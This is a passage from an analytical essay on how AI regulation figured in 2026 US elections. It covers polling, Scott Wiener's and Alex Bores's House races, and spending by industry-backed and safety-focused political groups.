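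In March 2026, 57 percent of voters in a national NBC News poll thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. A Massachusetts poll that GBH (2026) reported in July found general support for nine AI rules, including requirements to report urgent safety problems within 24 hours and penalties of up to $1 million per violation. California had already enacted similar provisions in SB 53.

The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns for stricter rules, surveyed the California district of Jay Obernolte, the Republican who was then working with Lori Trahan on a federal override of state laws. It reported that 56 percent of respondents opposed his efforts to weaken California's laws on catastrophic risk. The phrase "efforts to weaken" probably increased opposition, but the result suggests that state AI laws had support in a district that elected a Republican.

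But few voters considered AI a priority. It ranked 29th of 39 issues in a Blue Rose Research poll of more than 6,000 people, even though it had grown in importance more than any other issue (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). A candidate could therefore hold an unpopular position on AI and lose few votes over it.

### Scott Wiener's campaign for Pelosi's seat

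Wiener's main opponents in San Francisco were two progressive Democrats. Connie Chan was a member of the city's Board of Supervisors with strong union support. Saikat Chakrabarti, a wealthy former software engineer, had been chief of staff to Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. KQED (2026) described Wiener as more moderate. That fits poorly with the faction explanation, since Wiener, who wrote California's best-known AI safety bills, came from the more business-friendly side of his party.

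Pelosi said little about the race until a few weeks before the June primary, when she endorsed Chan. In the statement quoted in ABC30's *State Sen. Scott Wiener advances to general election*, she said she knew the district, Congress and Chan, and did not mention AI. Her endorsement doesn't show whether she opposed SB 1047 to help her daughter win the seat, as some people suspected in 2024.

Chan and Chakrabarti both wanted more AI regulation, according to Mission Local (2026). Chan doubted that the technology was advancing as fast as the industry claimed, and wanted separate rules for its use in health care, education, entertainment and the workplace. Newsom had argued similarly in his veto message that the law should account for how people use AI. Chakrabarti thought the regulations under discussion were "nothing near the scale of the problem" and proposed public ownership stakes in AI companies.

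Both also said states should be free to go further than a federal AI law. Voters who wanted light regulation or a single national standard had no leading candidate who agreed with them.

AI became an issue mainly through arguments about money. When Wiener's campaign used Anthropic's technology to build a chatbot that mocked Chan's record, Chan's spokesperson said Wiener was "bought and paid for by Big AI" (Gazetteer SF's *A parody Connie Chan chatbot is Scott Wiener’s newest tactic*). Wiener's spokesperson replied that he had written "the landmark AI safety laws".

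Wiener received substantial help from people in the industry. Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports AI safety rules and received money from Anthropic, gave $3.5 million to Abundant Future, a political committee that backed him, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Anthropic employees gave $202,199 directly to his campaign (Transformer). Mission Local reported that OpenAI employees also gave generously to support him, although their company's leaders had opposed SB 1047.

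Much of this money came from people and groups who wanted stricter rules for frontier models, though Chan's spokesperson treated it as money from a single industry that wanted a favor. The tracker lists no AI group that spent money against Wiener.

Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, fought SB 1047 in 2024 but later supported Wiener's run for Congress and donated to his campaign. In March 2026 the two promoted a state bill to make it easier to sue the largest technology companies for anticompetitive behavior.

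The two finalists differed more clearly on housing than on AI, and Ballotpedia's *Two Democratic candidates running in the general election* (2026) is about their opposing housing policies. Chakrabarti ran to Wiener's left on Israel, according to The Jerusalem Post.

In the primary, Wiener received 41 percent of the vote, Chan about 29 percent and Chakrabarti nearly 15 percent, according to preliminary results (Rodríguez (2026), *Wiener, Chan advance to general election for CA's 11th Congressional District*). California sends the top two candidates to the general election even if they belong to the same party. Wiener beat Chan in November, as CBS News projected in *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026). Chan conceded soon after, saying she no longer saw a path to victory (Lopez (2026), *Connie Chan concedes in congressional race to replace Pelosi*).

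Zhou and Gilman (2026), in *Scott Wiener’s experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole*, counted at least $18 million in spending to support Wiener and $5 million to support Chan. Even if Abundant Future spent all of Public First Action's $3.5 million on Wiener, that money was less than a fifth of the spending behind him, and he would have had a large financial advantage without it.

### Alex Bores and the money in Manhattan

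Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, ran in the 12th district, where Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring. His main rival in the Democratic primary was Micah Lasher, another Assembly member. The field also included Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family, and George Conway, a lawyer and activist.

Leading the Future, the super PAC backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light, national regulation of AI and made Bores its chief target. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. Public First Action and its affiliated super PACs defended Bores.

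| Date | Spent against Bores by industry-backed groups | Spent for Bores by groups favoring AI safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | $1.1 million | $450,000 |
| Later in the campaign | $4.17 million | $5.5 million |
| By the 23 June primary | About $8 million | $19 million |

In four months, Bores's supporters went from spending less than half as much as Leading the Future to spending more than twice as much. The February figures come from Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026), the next from an earlier version of Transformer's tracker, and the last from Rogelberg.

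He still lost, 39 to 35 percent, with most votes counted (Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026)). NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* called the result one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election.

Lasher's win was a strange victory for opponents of regulation because he had cosponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). In his victory speech, he told the two AI companies most closely associated with the spending, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." Rogelberg wrote that Lasher promised the same AI agenda as Bores.

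Lasher also had advantages unrelated to AI. Nadler and Governor Kathy Hochul, his former boss, endorsed him. A super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million to support him, bringing outside spending against Bores or for Lasher to about $18 million, nearly as much as Bores's side spent. City & State (2026) also described the result as a win for Manhattan's West Side, which Lasher represented, over Bores's East Side.

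Leading the Future's attacks may have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel of Encode, one of SB 1047's sponsors, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the group got involved, and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes" of winning. Calvin had reason to play down the defeat, but the attacks did make Bores nationally known and attracted $19 million in support. Nobody can know how he would have done without the attacks and the support they attracted.

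### AI campaign groups in other races

Leading the Future raised $125 million by the end of 2025, and Public First Action had raised $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to an article that Ted Lieu's office reposted. Public First Action does not disclose its donors, but Anthropic announced a $20 million gift, and Transformer's tracker later put Anthropic's total gifts at $40 million. A spokesperson for Public First Action said the first $20 million was only for educating the public about AI policy, though such a restriction still leaves more of other donors' money available for campaigns.

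Rogelberg reported that by late June, industry-backed groups had spent $22 million on the 2026 elections and groups favoring safety rules had spent nearly $28 million. The safety groups had spent about two-thirds of their total, $19 million, on supporting Bores, who lost. The industry-backed groups had spread their money more widely.

Neither network belonged to one party. Leading the Future supported Democrats such as Ritchie Torres of New York and Rob Menendez of New Jersey (Gizmodo (2026)). Public First Action had separate Democratic and Republican affiliates. Paul Jorgensen, who studies campaign finance, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the AI industry was trying to expand its influence in both parties.

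The Tech Oversight Project had collected more than 175 of the AI industry's advertisements by August, and researchers said most did not discuss AI, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026). The same article reported that more than $20 million, mostly from Meta and Google, had gone to races for state office. If the advertisements were about other issues, the votes they won are weak evidence of what people thought of AI regulation.

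The results in California in November were mixed.

| District | AI groups' spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 19th | $599,280 from industry-backed groups for Jimmy Panetta, a Democrat | Panetta won |
| 23rd | $400,130 from industry-backed groups for Jay Obernolte, a Republican | Obernolte won |
| 34th | $712,000 from safety groups against Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat, and $300,000 for Angela Gonzales-Torres, also a Democrat | Gonzales-Torres won |

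Transformer's tracker shows money from only one of the two networks in each of these races, so none was a contest between them. Panetta and Obernolte won, as sitting members of Congress usually do. Gomez was also a sitting member, so his defeat is more notable, but $1 million of spending does not show that AI was the reason. Obernolte kept his seat five months after the poll in which most of the constituents surveyed opposed his position on state AI laws.

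Adam Kovacevich founded the Chamber of Progress, which had opposed SB 1047. In June he made a similar point about the whole campaign, telling Rogelberg that AI groups mostly supported incumbents. He thought it was too early to call either side's strategy a success or a failure, and he was not convinced that AI was a top priority for voters.

### What the two House races are evidence of

Both races were between Democrats, so party cannot explain why AI groups supported one candidate and attacked another. In San Francisco, Republicans and independents could also vote in both rounds, but both candidates in November were Democrats. In Manhattan, people with large stakes in AI spent $8 million to defeat a Democrat, while others with large stakes in AI helped pay for the $19 million campaign to elect him.

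This supports the industry hypothesis in one respect, because donors within a single party were divided over regulation. But under that hypothesis the industry and safety advocates are on opposite sides, and here the industry itself was divided, as it had been over SB 1047. The advocates' largest known corporate donor was a leading AI developer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to Public First, one of the group's super PACs (Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*).

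Anthropic may have had a commercial motive, as in 2024, but that is a weaker explanation for the $263,000 of their own money that its employees gave directly to Bores's campaign. An employee gains little from a rule that helps their employer slightly.

The votes are much weaker evidence than the money. Lasher and Bores agreed on most AI policy, and Wiener and his opponents agreed on the need for more regulation, so neither electorate had a clear choice between strict and light rules. In both races, the candidates' endorsements, experience and positions on other issues could account for the result.

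Kovacevich thought the spending was partly meant for other politicians. In his view, Leading the Future wanted to show them that writing an AI law without the industry's input would make them a target, and Public First Action wanted to show them that the group would protect them. The attack on Bores had little visible deterrent effect on Democrats in Congress. Within six months of his defeat, they had proposed three bills that would let the federal government block dangerous models.
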